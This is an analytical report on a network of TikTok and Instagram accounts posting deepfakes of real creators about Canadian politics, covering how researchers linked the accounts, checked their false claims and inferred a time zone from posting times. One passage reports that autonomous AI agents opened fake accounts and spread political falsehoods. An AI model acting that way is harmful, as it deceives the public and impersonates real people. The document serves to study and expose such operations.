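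A title such as "40,000 Canadians are out of work" would score far lower, although it makes much the same claim. Ross and colleagues therefore also extracted about 300,000 claims from the videos and grouped them by meaning. This catches rewritten scripts, but shared claims are weaker evidence of a connection, because unconnected people who follow the same news also repeat the same claims.

Word-for-word repetition is stronger evidence. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) describes at least 40 Chinese-language clips in which different AI narrators delivered identical anti-government scripts. But repeated words can also be stolen, and a search for matching speech would link the avatars that recite comedians' routines to the comedians. An investigator has to check who posted the words first before adding an account to a network.

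### Accounts wrongly included and accounts missed

Real people sometimes post the same material as a deceptive network. In a Moldovan case, accounts that used AI-generated videos to stir up protests tagged well-known local influencers, some of whom then uploaded similar content. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) documents this with screenshots. A search by format and topic could have picked up these influencers' accounts too, whatever their reasons for posting.

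One such mistake can lead to others when the search runs in rounds. If an investigator wrongly includes a person who reposts captions from all over TikTok, those captions become the search terms for the next round. The investigator can reduce this risk by requiring each new account to be linked, through different captions, to several accounts already in the network.

Investigators can also accept weaker evidence for accounts near the edge of a network. In a YouTube case in the AI Incident Database, they traced email addresses on the channels' pages to three operators. One channel gave no address, but they included it partly because it listed its location as Nigeria, which many unconnected channels could also list.

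Ross and colleagues searched YouTube for the video titles of one channel that journalists had already exposed, which brought up more than 1,000 channels. They cut these to 35 by setting a very high threshold for similar titles. They then checked the 35 by hand and removed any that were genuine or plausibly genuine, or that did not concentrate on Alberta's secession, which left 20.

Some of the 15 removed accounts may have been equally deceptive channels about other subjects. Leaving out plausibly genuine accounts makes the final count too low, but a missing account barely changes the picture of a network of 293. It would be worse to list a real person, who would then stand accused of working for a foreign deception campaign.

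A text search also misses accounts that post no text of their own. Ioniță and Voinea's *Mirror Mirror on the Digital Wall* examined 100 inauthentic Facebook accounts during Moldova's elections and found identical profiles among inauthentic TikTok accounts. The Facebook accounts shared posts in groups, reacted to content and followed one another. If the Stolen Faces network had helper accounts like these, a search of captions would not have found them.

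Even specialists with inside data miss accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published a list of 90 accounts on X that it had connected to influence networks. Researchers checking that list found 21 more accounts that appeared to belong to a Chinese network, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*.

Comparing two searches that use different methods can help estimate how many accounts both missed. Suppose a text search finds 200 accounts, a search for matching footage finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The text search found two thirds of the accounts that the footage search found. If it also found two thirds of the whole network, the network has about 300 accounts. The two searches found 250 different accounts, so about 50 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if the accounts that are easy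 to find by text are also easy to find by footage, which is likely when operators reuse scripts and footage together.

### The case that the accounts are inauthentic

When a fake video's source clip is known, comparing the two shows that the creator never said the words in the fake. This proves that the video misleads viewers about who is speaking, but it does not connect Raven, the Instagram account that used Ashley Hetherington's face, to any of the other 292 accounts.

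Using someone's face without permission can involve different kinds of deception. In the case of the Alberta channels, a Calgary voice actor recorded a script about separatism as an audition, and the recording ended up on YouTube, a CBC reporter told BTPM (2026). Unlike Hetherington, he had spoken the words attributed to him.

None of the network's 3,201 videos disclosed that AI had made or altered them. One missing label proves little, because honest people also forget labels or don't bother with them, but omitting them from every video looks like a practice. A single operator's decision could explain all the omissions, so they aren't 3,201 separate pieces of evidence of bad faith. Still, the lack of any disclosure makes it hard to argue that the accounts were openly demonstrating what AI can do.

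The shared captions, scripts and typing errors show that the accounts drew on common material. This would have been harmless if disclosed, but the accounts were presented as separate.

Together, these findings support the conclusion that the network misled people about both who was speaking and how many people agreed. A viewer who sees three creators on three accounts worry about the same layoffs may think that three people have reached the same view, even though none of the three said it and the words may all come from one script.

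This reasoning works best for accounts with at least one video that the researchers matched to a source clip. An account that joined the list through a shared caption still needs its own check, since an account can copy a caption without posting a deepfake. The figure of 226 impersonated people suggests that the researchers made many such matches, but it counts faces, not accounts, and one account can use several faces.

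There is strong evidence that the network is inauthentic and good evidence that its accounts used common material. Whether one person or organisation controlled all 293 accounts is much less certain.

### Fans, jokers, copycats and customers

The accounts are unlikely to be run by fans, although fans do repost creators' footage without asking. A fan of Andrei Jikh would normally want people to hear what Jikh said, and would have no reason to give him six speeches that contradict each other. Fans of different creators would also be unlikely to make the same typing errors.

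Parody is a better defence for a single video, because an unlabelled joke can work if the audience recognises it. But a dating creator solemnly reading out job losses gives viewers little sign that it is a joke. Parody is also harder to argue when hundreds of accounts use the same words.

Independent copycats are harder to rule out. The tools are so easy to use that people can make deepfakes "out of pure boredom", the technology commentator Mohit Rajhans told Serapio. Someone who sees a fake doing well can download it and repost it with the same caption. The hope of an audience is a better explanation than boredom for a network that posts 108 videos a day.

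The Alberta case gives this explanation some support. After the report came out, a Dutchman who ran one of the channels denied that there was a coordinated network and said many of the videos existed because channels copied each other, according to Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) links him and two other people to an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels. Students of the same course could easily produce near-identical channels without taking orders.

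Ross and colleagues measured five signs of coordination on those channels: similar language, similar titles, shared news clips, near-identical introductions and repeated claims. One copied script can produce matches in language, titles and claims, so five matches may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence, although they describe the signals as independent.

Better evidence comes from behaviour that an outsider could not copy. For example, Lavigne and colleagues studied Facebook pages that were created and renamed in synchronised batches. Someone who stole a story from one of these pages would not know that its owner was about to rename it. Ross and colleagues also found commenters who turned up on the same videos, often within minutes of upload. The most coordinated of them commented on the same videos about a hundred times as often as random groups of equally active accounts.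 The comparison with equally active accounts is needed because busy users will sometimes comment on the same videos by chance.

Similar tests could separate copycats from a common supplier in the Stolen Faces network. Copycats mostly reuse scripts from videos that are already popular. If accounts reused scripts from videos with almost no views, or posted the same new script within minutes of each other, someone was probably distributing the scripts. The accounts' posting and registration times also point towards a common operation, since copycats could live anywhere.

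Those times are equally consistent with unrelated customers using one video service. *Désinformation et IA* (Malherbe, 2026) describes a start-up that sells accounts, content and fake engagement in a single subscription. A hack revealed that the start-up had 1,100 phones and ran hundreds of AI-generated influencers on TikTok to advertise products. A service like that would leave its own templates, working hours and typing errors on every customer's account.

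However, customers would normally want different things, and 84% of the network's videos were about Canada. It seems unlikely that dozens of unconnected buyers would all order Canadian trade news. This argument holds only if the search could have found videos on other subjects. Ross and colleagues deliberately dropped channels that weren't about Alberta, and if Steel and colleagues did something similar, the political focus would partly reflect their own selection. A simple check would be to search for the same captions and errors in videos about diets or cosmetics.

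The accounts would still be inauthentic if copycats or customers of a video service ran them, because those people would be posting undisclosed fakes of real people. If the operators all bought their videos from one service, the accounts would also still be coordinated in the sense that they used shared material. Either explanation would change how many people were responsible and whether they had a common aim.

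### How the network fits TikTok's rules

TikTok bans several kinds of deception that require different proof. Pegum (2024), then TikTok's head of product for authenticity and transparency, set out the rules as of December 2024 in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*. Accounts may not pose as another real person unless they are clearly labelled as parody. They may not pose as an invented person if there is demonstrated intent to mislead. TikTok also bans spam and the use of automation to register or operate accounts in bulk.

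The impersonation rule fits the network imperfectly. Raven used Hetherington's face but not her name, so the account did not exactly claim to be her. Raven is on Instagram, where TikTok's rules don't apply, but a TikTok account that showed a real person's face under a made-up identity would fall somewhere between the bans on impersonation and fake personas. A moderator could reasonably treat the video as impersonation and the account as a fake persona.

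TikTok reserves its most serious category, covert influence operations, for networks whose accounts coordinate with each other, mislead users or TikTok's systems, and try to manipulate public debate to affect what people believe or decide. The Stolen Faces network clearly misled users. The shared scripts are good evidence that its accounts coordinated, especially as Pegum counts working together to spread the same narrative as coordination. The network's political subjects suggest it may have tried to manipulate public debate, but the researchers say they don't know what it was for.

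TikTok could remove the accounts despite that uncertainty. Pegum writes that people often exploit elections to make money, and that TikTok removes them under its other rules when they don't meet the tests for covert influence.

She also argues that inauthentic behaviour visible from outside is usually not part of a covert influence network, because the operators of such networks work harder to hide their connections. The repeated typing errors look careless, but TikTok has an interest in playing down what outsiders find, and careless operators can still have political aims.

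TikTok can look for evidence that outside researchers can't see, such as several accounts using the same device. In September 2024 it disrupted a network of 42 accounts that targeted German politics and coordinated through a messaging platform outside TikTok. Device records for the 257 TikTok accounts could show fairly quickly whether they belonged to one operator, a service with many customers or unconnected people.

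## What the videos claimed and what was false

About 84% of the network's videos were about Canada. Videos about the trade war with the United States, a category in which Steel and colleagues include tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic fallout, drew 71% of the plays. Other videos covered Alberta's referendum, the elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms, according to Serapio.

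The 84% is a better guide to the operators' interests than the 71%, because it is a share of the videos they chose to make. The 71% is a share of plays, so it is the better measure of what reached an audience, but it also depends on what TikTok and Instagram recommended and what people kept watching. An operator who made equal numbers of videos about tariffs and elections could still get most of their plays from the tariff videos.

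Sorting the videos by subject takes some judgement because many fit more than one. In Raven's reel, Ashley Hetherington appears to discuss job losses, tariffs and Alberta's referendum within 200 seconds. Giving each video one label means choosing its main subject, while allowing several can make the shares add up to more than 100%. With several labels, the elections could have drawn more than 29% of plays even though the trade war drew 71%. "Economic fallout" is also a broad category. A video about layoffs belongs there if the speaker blames tariffs, but perhaps not if the speaker blames interest rates.

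### The 48-hour ultimatum

In the network's most-played story, Donald Trump gave Canada a 48-hour ultimatum and Mark Carney replied by cancelling eight billion dollars of US military contracts. Steel and colleagues call the ultimatum fabricated. Guglielminetti's summary in Mon Carnet is the source for Carney's supposed reply and for the count of 129 accounts posting the story in 161 videos.

| | Videos | Plays | Average plays per video |
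|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum story | 161 | 5.1 million | 31,700 |
| All other videos | 3,040 | 17.0 million | 5,600 |
| Whole network | 3,201 | 22.1 million | 6,900 |

About 5% of the videos therefore produced about 23% of the plays. If Steel and colleagues counted the story under the trade war, it accounted for nearly a third of that subject's plays. Without it, the trade war would still have made up about 62% of the remaining plays.

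The average doesn't show that a typical ultimatum video did well. If one video had drawn three million plays, the other 160 would have averaged about 13,000. Some of the videos may also have been online longer than the rest of the network's output, much of which dates from the last few weeks.

The 129 accounts that posted the story made up 44% of the network and posted it an average of only 1.25 times each, so the total can't be explained by a few accounts repeating it. The network had only three active accounts at the beginning, so much of the posting must have come after it had grown. If the operators kept using the story for weeks, many viewers would have heard about a 48-hour deadline that should already have passed.

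### What the two governments did

Trump did set short deadlines that summer. He announced the three-day pause on 18 August, less than two hours before the 50% tariffs were due to start, CP24 (2026) reported. After they took effect on 22 August, Carney scheduled retaliatory tariffs for 8 September, according to Michigan Public (2026). The retaliatory tariffs covered $20 billion of US goods, including steel, dairy products, electronics and farm equipment, according to DW.

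The closest thing to a real ultimatum came on 24 August, when Trump told Canada's leaders to "fall in line" or face consequences "far WORSE" than the existing tariffs, according to Gillies's *Canada to announce retaliatory tariffs* (2026). He also threatened 50% tariffs on Canadian vehicles, auto parts and steel, but said the auto tariffs would begin the following year, not in two days. Carney talked that day about targeted retaliation to protect Canadian workers and businesses. Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, made more drastic threats, saying he might cut off electricity and critical minerals.

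The invented reply about military contracts also had some basis in the news. Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35 fighter jets from the American company Lockheed Martin, and Carney later ordered a review of the purchase. He has also said Canada should "no longer send three-quarters of our defense capital spending to America". On 10 August, three days after the network began posting, Defence Minister David McGuinty acknowledged that the review had come up in the trade talks, according to Trinh's *F-35 review part of ‘extremely complex’ negotiation as trade talks continue* (2026).

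But Canada did not cancel the jets. The government was still considering its options on 3 September, Coyne reported in *Canada won’t rush decision on F-35 deal amid U.S. trade tensions* (2026). In early October it still had not decided and had no deadline, and it had committed to buying only 16 of the 88 jets, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026).

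The nearest real event came that October, when Canada paused a plan to buy 16 Black Hawk helicopters, as Bhatta reported in *After F-35 Fallout, Canada Puts 16 US Black Hawk Deal on Hold* (2026). Pausing a planned purchase is a much smaller step than cancelling eight billion dollars of contracts.

On 23 November, after the network's videos had been circulating for months, the Pentagon publicly criticised Canada for reconsidering the F-35. ABC News' *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending* (2026) describes the purchase as still under review. If Carney had cancelled contracts on the scale the videos claimed, the Pentagon would have criticised those cancellations, a much more serious matter than a review.

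The ultimatum itself is harder to check in one respect, because Trump doesn't carry out all his threats. Early in 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China, but never imposed it, as Grantham-Philips notes. A video reporting that threat would still have been accurate. A fact-checker therefore has to look for the ultimatum in Trump's posts, his speeches and the news coverage, not just check whether anything happened after 48 hours. A US president who publicly gave a neighbouring country two days to comply would leave plenty of traces, so finding none is strong evidence that the story is false.

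Viewers also couldn't safely judge a story by how likely it sounded. Trump did sign an executive order renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America", as AM800 CKLW reported, but someone comparing that headline with the invented one might well have thought the lake story was false.

### Messages for different audiences

The network's videos promoted several political positions. Creators appeared to attack Trump's policies in some and Carney's government in others. Some videos warned of economic collapse, some praised Canada's independence from the United States, and others supported Alberta's separation from Canada. Steel and colleagues conclude that the operators were willing to spread falsehoods that turned Canadians against the United States, their own government and one another. Their key takeaways give no percentages for these messages, so the mix could have been even or mostly of one kind.

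Some of the messages are compatible, since a Canadian can reasonably blame Trump for imposing tariffs and Carney for handling them badly. Others are harder to reconcile. Some videos expressed pride in a Canada that stands on its own, while others supported breaking it up. Within a week, one account had its fake Andrei Jikh give speeches about both collapse and renewal.

Counting videos by subject hides these differences. A video blaming Trump for a factory closure and one blaming Carney for the same closure would both count as trade-war videos. To measure political slant, researchers would have to record whom each script blames and what it encourages viewers to support. Two people would normally do this separately for the same videos and compare their answers, since they won't always agree on whether a script is praising Carney or mocking him.

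The ultimatum story would be hard to classify this way because viewers could take the cancelled contracts as good news about Carney if they want Canada to stand up to Trump, or as proof that he is reckless if their jobs depend on exports. The operators lightly edited some of the scripts they reused, and changing a sentence or two would be enough to encourage either reading.

### False claims, true claims and opinions

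All the deepfakes mislead viewers about who is speaking, but the statements in them can be false, true or a matter of opinion. The second statement in this table is an invented example, and the others come from the network's videos.

| Statement | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trump gave Canada a 48-hour ultimatum | Factual claim | False |
| The United States put 50% tariffs on Canadian cement and hockey equipment | Factual claim | True from 22 August |
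| Canada's economy is "collapsing even faster than previously thought" | Opinion with a factual claim inside it | Depends on the figures behind it |
| Canada is building a future beyond the United States | Mostly opinion | No figure could settle it |

The Jikh reel of 23 October described a collapse as happening "faster than previously thought". A fact-checker can't do much with the word "collapsing" alone, because people use it for anything from a slowdown to a depression. But "faster than previously thought" implies that someone published an estimate and then revised it for the worse, so a fact-checker can ask for both numbers. If nobody can produce them, the claim is unsupported, which is a weaker finding than false, because an estimate could exist that the checker didn't find.

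The reel of 26 October opens with a warning about what "this real estate correction" is going to do. Nobody can call a forecast false on the day it appears, but the phrase implies that property prices were already falling, and sales data can show whether they were.

Fast-moving news can also make an accurate script false. A script written on the afternoon of 18 August saying that the new tariffs would start at midnight would have been correct at the time but wrong by the end of the evening, when Trump announced the pause. Honest commentators make this kind of error too, and TikTok may recommend a video days after its upload, so the error would tell a fact-checker little about whether the writer meant to deceive. An invented ultimatum is stronger evidence of intent to deceive, because it was never true.

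Accurate scripts could help the network deceive people, since a viewer who recognises real news in one video has less reason to doubt the next one.

Checking the words helps least when a fake video expresses an opinion. Plenty of Canadians sincerely believe that Canada should depend less on the United States, and no fact-check can refute that view. But a fake in which Jikh expresses it also makes the false claim that he said it, however sensible the opinion may be. A follower who trusts him might also take the opinion more seriously than if it came from a stranger.

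### What the fact-check covered

Steel and colleagues write that "the most-watched videos we checked contain clear falsehoods". This finding doesn't give an error rate for all 3,201 videos. Falsehoods may be more common in the popular ones, since an invented ultimatum is more exciting than an accurate account of a negotiation. Starting with the videos that reached the most people still makes sense when time is limited.

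If all 161 videos about the ultimatum presented the story as true, at least 5% of the network's videos contained a fabrication, and those videos drew at least 23% of the plays. False stories in other videos would raise both figures. The finding sets no maximum, so it doesn't show whether most of the videos were accurate or nearly all of them were false.

In June, the researchers' own institution, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), had reported on the 340 Facebook pages. It fact-checked 5,894 posts from pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. The posts typically combined a real topic with an invented quotation, statistic or dramatised account. The ultimatum story similarly combined a real trade war with an invented threat. That similarity doesn't justify applying the 54% figure to Stolen Faces, though, because operators who weren't seeking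 advertising money may have used different kinds of scripts.

Fact-checkers could estimate the share of Stolen Faces videos that contained falsehoods by checking a random sample. If they checked 200 videos and found falsehoods in half, the share for the whole network would probably be within about seven percentage points of 50%. To estimate the share of plays that went to videos with falsehoods, they could draw a second sample in which each video's chance of being chosen was proportional to its number of plays.

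Reused scripts would save fact-checkers much of the work, because one check of the ultimatum story covers every video that repeats it. Checkers would still have to read the edited versions, because changing "Trump gave Canada 48 hours" to "Trump could give Canada 48 hours" turns a false report into speculation.

They would also have to decide whether to count videos containing falsehoods or individual false claims. A reel as long as Raven's, at roughly 500 words, has room for a dozen or more factual claims, and a single false one would put it among the videos containing falsehoods. A 20-second video has room for far fewer, so two networks with equally careless scripts could have very different error rates per video just because one made longer videos. Counting false claims as a share of all factual claims would allow a fairer comparison, but it takes much longer, and a minor error about a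 date would count as much as an invented ultimatum.

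## Where the network was run from and what it may have been for

Steel and colleagues conclude that the network's operators were "almost certainly" outside North America, because the accounts' posting and registration times don't fit the continent's time zones. Activity dropped during nighttime hours in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts also had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China, which the researchers call "the only lead we have on a country". Instagram labels Raven, the account that used Ashley Hetherington's face, as based in China.

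Serapio gave the network's possible region as "east or south Asia". Steel and colleagues gave it as East and Southeast Asia, which includes Vietnam and the Philippines but not India or Pakistan.

### How posting times point to a time zone

People who post only while they are awake leave a gap of several hours in their posting at about the same time each day. An investigator can find this gap by collecting the time of every post and counting the posts in each hour of the day.

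A TikTok video's ID number contains its posting time. The ID of Hetherington's dating video is 7652448656527772959. Dividing it by 2^32 and dropping the remainder gives 1,781,724,546, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to when the video was posted. That time is 19:29 UTC on 17 June 2026, or 15:29 in New York. The ID numbers of newer TikTok accounts usually contain a registration time in the same form.

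As a hypothetical example, suppose the network was inactive every day from 01:00 to 06:00 at UTC+8, the time zone of China and the Philippines.

| City | Offset from UTC in September | Quiet hours in local time |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −7 | 10:00 to 15:00 |
| Toronto | −4 | 13:00 to 18:00 |
| London | +1 | 18:00 to 23:00 |
| Moscow | +3 | 20:00 to 01:00 |
| Delhi | +5:30 | 22:30 to 03:30 |
| Hanoi | +7 | 00:00 to 05:00 |
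| Beijing, Manila | +8 | 01:00 to 06:00 |
| Tokyo | +9 | 02:00 to 07:00 |

Most people in Hanoi, Beijing and Tokyo are asleep during these hours. The gap covers the evening in London and Moscow, so Europe fits almost as badly as North America. Delhi is borderline because the gap begins at a reasonable bedtime but ends at 3:30 a.m.

Toronto is 12 hours behind Beijing in summer, so accounts that were busy from 13:00 to 18:00 Beijing time were busy from 01:00 to 06:00 in Toronto. An operator in Toronto would have had to post through the night and stop every afternoon for three months. School or an afternoon job could explain the quiet afternoons, but a person with that schedule would usually sleep at night. Someone who works nights could have kept those hours, which is one reason to say "almost certainly" and not "certainly".

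A clear gap in this much data is unlikely to be due to chance. If the operators had posted evenly around the clock, about 670 of the 3,201 videos would have appeared in any five-hour stretch of the day. The posts aren't fully independent, because one person may upload twenty in a row, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the 90 days showed the gap.

### Ways the times could mislead

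With a scheduling tool, someone in Toronto could make an account appear to run on Beijing time, but this seems unlikely to happen by accident. People usually schedule posts for when their audience is awake, so someone trying to reach Canadians wouldn't choose to stop every afternoon and post all night. An operator in Asia who scheduled posts for Canadian viewers would tend to fill the afternoon gap. The fact that the gap remained suggests that the operators mostly posted during their own day.

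Registration times are a useful check on this, because someone usually has to be at a phone or computer to sign up. They are less useful if the operators bought the accounts, because a seller may have opened an account long before the buyer used it and may also have chosen its language and country. The buyer would still control when the account posted after the sale. Ross and colleagues found that a few of the Alberta secession channels had earlier carried quite different videos, some of them 18 years old, and that one channel switched to true crime during the study. They explain that platforms often trust older accounts more, so buying and rebranding one can be worthwhile.

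A virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country, which can mislead a platform that uses the connection to locate an account. It doesn't change when the operator sleeps, so the times an account is active may still hint at the operator's time zone.

Hired operators are harder to allow for, because every clue could be accurate and still describe only the contractor. For example, a company in Manila working for a client in Calgary would register accounts and post videos on Manila time. The finding that the operators were outside North America therefore applies only to whoever did the posting, and a client, if there was one, could have lived anywhere.

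Clock changes are another way to test which time zone the operators kept. Toronto and New York put their clocks back on 1 November, while China, Vietnam and the Philippines keep the same time all year. If the operators had kept to Toronto time, the gap would have moved an hour later in UTC that day. But the researchers stopped collecting data on 4 November, which leaves only a few days to compare.

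Holidays could be more helpful, since they can separate countries that share a time zone. Manila keeps the same time as Beijing but does not share China's long National Day holiday, so a sharp drop in posting in the week from 1 October would support the Chinese lead. The lack of a drop would be weaker evidence against it, since people who run online businesses often work through holidays.

### Outside North America, in China or working for China

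"Almost certainly" is a strong phrase. Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, uses "almost certain" for a likelihood of 95% to 99% in its report *Tariff Tirade*. It rates the quality of its evidence separately, with medium confidence for information that it can't sufficiently corroborate or that is open to several interpretations. Steel and colleagues may not use the same scale, but evidence quality matters here too, because posting times and registration times both support the claim about North America, while the claim about China depends on settings that have several plausible explanations.

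The Chinese language and UTC+8 time zone settings fit mainland China, but also Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use Chinese. Traditional characters would suggest Taiwan or Hong Kong, and simplified ones the mainland, Singapore or Malaysia. The settings could also belong to an account seller or to someone who set up a batch of phones for a client.

In mainland China, the government blocks Instagram, and TikTok's parent company offers a separate app, Douyin, instead of TikTok. Someone in Shenzhen could run the accounts through a VPN, but Instagram might then list the accounts under the VPN's country. Raven's label could mean that the operator was in China and forgot to hide it, or that only the account's earlier history was Chinese. The number of accounts that shared these features also matters. If 200 of the 293 accounts had Chinese settings, a few purchases would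 be hard to accept as the explanation, but five such accounts could easily have come from one seller.

Nobody has established that the Chinese government directed the network. Learning whether the operators lived in China or Vietnam wouldn't settle the question, because many people in China run online businesses that have nothing to do with the state, and a government can hire contractors abroad.

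Investigators who connect a network to a government usually rely on its messages and its resemblance to earlier operations. Graphika used both to connect China to more than 1,000 accounts on X that posed as ordinary users in the United States and elsewhere and criticised American tariffs in 2025. The accounts had names such as "BriannaShaw", with no space, and some gave their location as "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia". On 15 April that year, a group of them linked to the same *Le Monde* article 87 times in 19 minutes. These details show coordination, but they have no particular connection to China.

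The accounts were linked to China by what they promoted and how they behaved. They consistently attacked Trump's tariffs, and smaller groups of them opposed the American military presence in Japan or advertised a Chinese transit visa. One group praised Canada for standing up to Washington. The accounts also behaved like earlier operations that investigators had attributed to Chinese state actors. Graphika described the operators as "very likely aligned with the interests of China" but did not name anyone.

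There is much less evidence of where the Stolen Faces network was run from or why. Its accounts didn't push any foreign government's narratives and took both sides in the trade war, according to CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026). The network therefore doesn't meet the test Graphika used, if that test is a fair one.

The lack of pro-Chinese messages makes state direction less likely but does not rule it out. Spamouflage, a long-running operation that several companies have linked to China, hides its propaganda among harmless human-interest posts, according to *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* by RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign interference. Graphika's *The #Americans* links Spamouflage to the accounts that posed as American voters before the midterms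 and spread divisive political claims. An operation that serves Beijing can therefore spend much of its time on other countries' political disputes.

### Three possible purposes

According to CityNews, the researchers suggest that someone may be paying the operators to influence Canadians, or that the operators may be building audiences to use later or testing a tool or service. Guglielminetti's summary in Mon Carnet describes the tests as trials of automated video production.

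Paid influence is the easiest explanation to reconcile with the lack of visible income, because outsiders would not see a client's payments. It would also explain why the accounts kept to politics. The mixed messages are harder to explain, because a client who wanted Canadians to resist Trump, or to give in to him, would have been paying for many videos that argued the opposite. CityNews also reports that the same narrators presented themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others.

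A client might have wanted Canadians to quarrel, without caring who won. The mixture of political videos is weak evidence for this, because nearly any mixture would fit. Better evidence would be messages matched to audiences, such as separatist videos on accounts that Albertans followed and patriotic ones on accounts popular in Ontario. The account that posted the Andrei Jikh fakes made no such effort, since it posted predictions of collapse and renewal within a week of each other. TikTok and Instagram might match videos to audiences anyway, by recommending each video to people who watch others like it.

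The dates of the videos would be a stronger test. A campaign paid to affect Alberta's referendum should have posted about it mostly before the vote on 19 October. Raven's reel, which discusses the referendum, appeared six days later. One reel proves little, particularly as the result was still in the news, but counting Alberta videos by day would show whether it was typical.

Operators building an audience to use later would have less need for a consistent message. They could try both sides of an argument and repeat whatever drew viewers, which fits the 161 videos about the invented Trump ultimatum. They would also earn nothing at first. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has described a recent precedent on Instagram. Operators of AI-generated personas built followings there with fabricated photographs of the personas beside celebrities, then earned money from synthetic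 explicit content on another site.

But the network had not built much of an audience. Its TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States, according to Steel and colleagues. That is about 119 for each of the 257 accounts. These two countries supplied most of the followers, so the overall average must be below 240. The Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied had a median of 11,000 followers. Many of the TikTok accounts were only weeks old, and having hundreds of accounts would limit the damage from losing any one. But someone who mainly wanted followers would normally put more work into the most successful accounts, and the network's average pace per account hardly changed as it grew.

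The network could have earned money that researchers couldn't see, because a platform's payments to an account holder leave no advertisement or shop link to find. In an earlier case, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reported that Facebook itself was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated posts. However, platforms generally reserve such payments for accounts with a sizeable following, and few of these accounts can have had one.

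The third explanation, a trial, would account for the use of six scripts with one clip of Jikh, the rapid addition of accounts and the operators' apparent indifference to what the videos argued. Posting on TikTok is also the only realistic way to find out whether TikTok catches a fake. But cheap production would leave much the same evidence. A real experiment should show more deliberate variation, such as one script posted on the same day with several faces or voices to compare the results. A trial also did not have to concentrate on Canada, although keeping to one subject makes results easier to compare.

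Others were certainly running trials at the time. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had recently used AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on platforms including TikTok and Instagram and filled them with false posts about politics. The campaigns were crude, but they show that a trial can also be a political operation when a government runs it.

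All of those campaigns, including the ones run from Iran and Israel, used Chinese AI models that anyone can download, so traces of Chinese software are a poor guide to who is using it. The nightly lull in the Stolen Faces network is some evidence against fully automatic operation, because software agents can run all night. The operators could have programmed a pause to make the network look human, but a pause meant to fool anyone would have matched nighttime in Canada.

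The messages contradicted each other, which makes audience building or a trial more likely than a campaign for a particular political outcome. Neither explanation fits perfectly, because the accounts had tiny followings and focused heavily on Canada. The three purposes can also overlap. A company could test its software on Canadian politics, keep the accounts that did well and later sell the service to a political client.

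### Comparisons with other networks

The same research group had found contradictory politics in a purely commercial operation five months earlier. Lavigne and colleagues report that the operation's 340 Facebook pages, largely run from Vietnam, reused one template for politicians from opposing parties. The operators didn't need to favour anyone, because they earned money when readers clicked through to websites with advertising. They published up to 3,919 posts in a day.

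The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites posing as American news outlets. That network earned money from hostility to immigrants and Muslims, and the websites gave the researchers a way to establish this motive. Stolen Faces differs from these commercial networks mainly in having no visible income.

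The 20 YouTube channels about Alberta leaned heavily in one direction. Ross and colleagues divided the videos into one-minute segments. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of segments portrayed the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40% on real separatist channels. About 7% favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on the real channels. The researchers considered political influence "a plausible objective" but did not reach a conclusion about the channels' origin or intent. The money-making course that DutchNews.nl later connected to the channels points to a commercial motive, which a consistent political message does not rule out.

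Narrators on those channels also made mistakes about Canada. One referred to the "Atlanta prosperity project" instead of the Alberta Prosperity Project, and another mispronounced Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan. One voice read the word "cough" aloud from the script. These errors suggest that the writers or speakers were outsiders, but they don't show which country they were from. Such errors may also become rarer as AI gets better at writing and reading scripts, whereas posting times would still show when a human operator was awake.

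Some one-sided material in American politics has also been made for money. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The videos showed real, paid actors, but the business depended on sensational scripts written with the help of AI.

The AI avatars that Hsu reported on for *The New York Times* in April 2026 look even more like a political campaign. The newspaper found at least 304 TikTok accounts on which attractive, AI-generated men and women praised Trump's movement. Trump reposted a video from at least one of them. Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) reports that experts could not tell whether a content farm, a foreign operation or an independent experimenter was responsible. TikTok reviewed the accounts and concluded that they belonged to "spammers" seeking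 engagement, not to a covert influence operation.

TikTok has records that journalists lack, so its conclusion carries some weight, although finding spam on its platform is less embarrassing than finding foreign interference. The figure of 304 is a count of similar accounts, which different people may have run. Steel and colleagues counted accounts that shared captions, titles and typing errors, which is better evidence of a single network.

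| Accounts | Design | Income | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Faces: 293 on TikTok and Instagram | Deepfakes of real creators, with messages on several sides | None visible | Unknown, almost certainly outside North America |
| Alberta channels: 20 on YouTube | Actors, AI voices and avatars, mostly stressing Alberta's grievances | Unresolved in the report, later linked to a money-making course | Three Dutch people, according to DutchNews.nl |
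| News pages: 340 on Facebook | Invented stories, reused for opposing politicians | Advertising | A commercial network, largely in Vietnam |
| Tariff accounts: at least 1,070 on X | Fake personas and stolen text, consistently against US tariffs | None reported | Unnamed, very likely aligned with China's interests |
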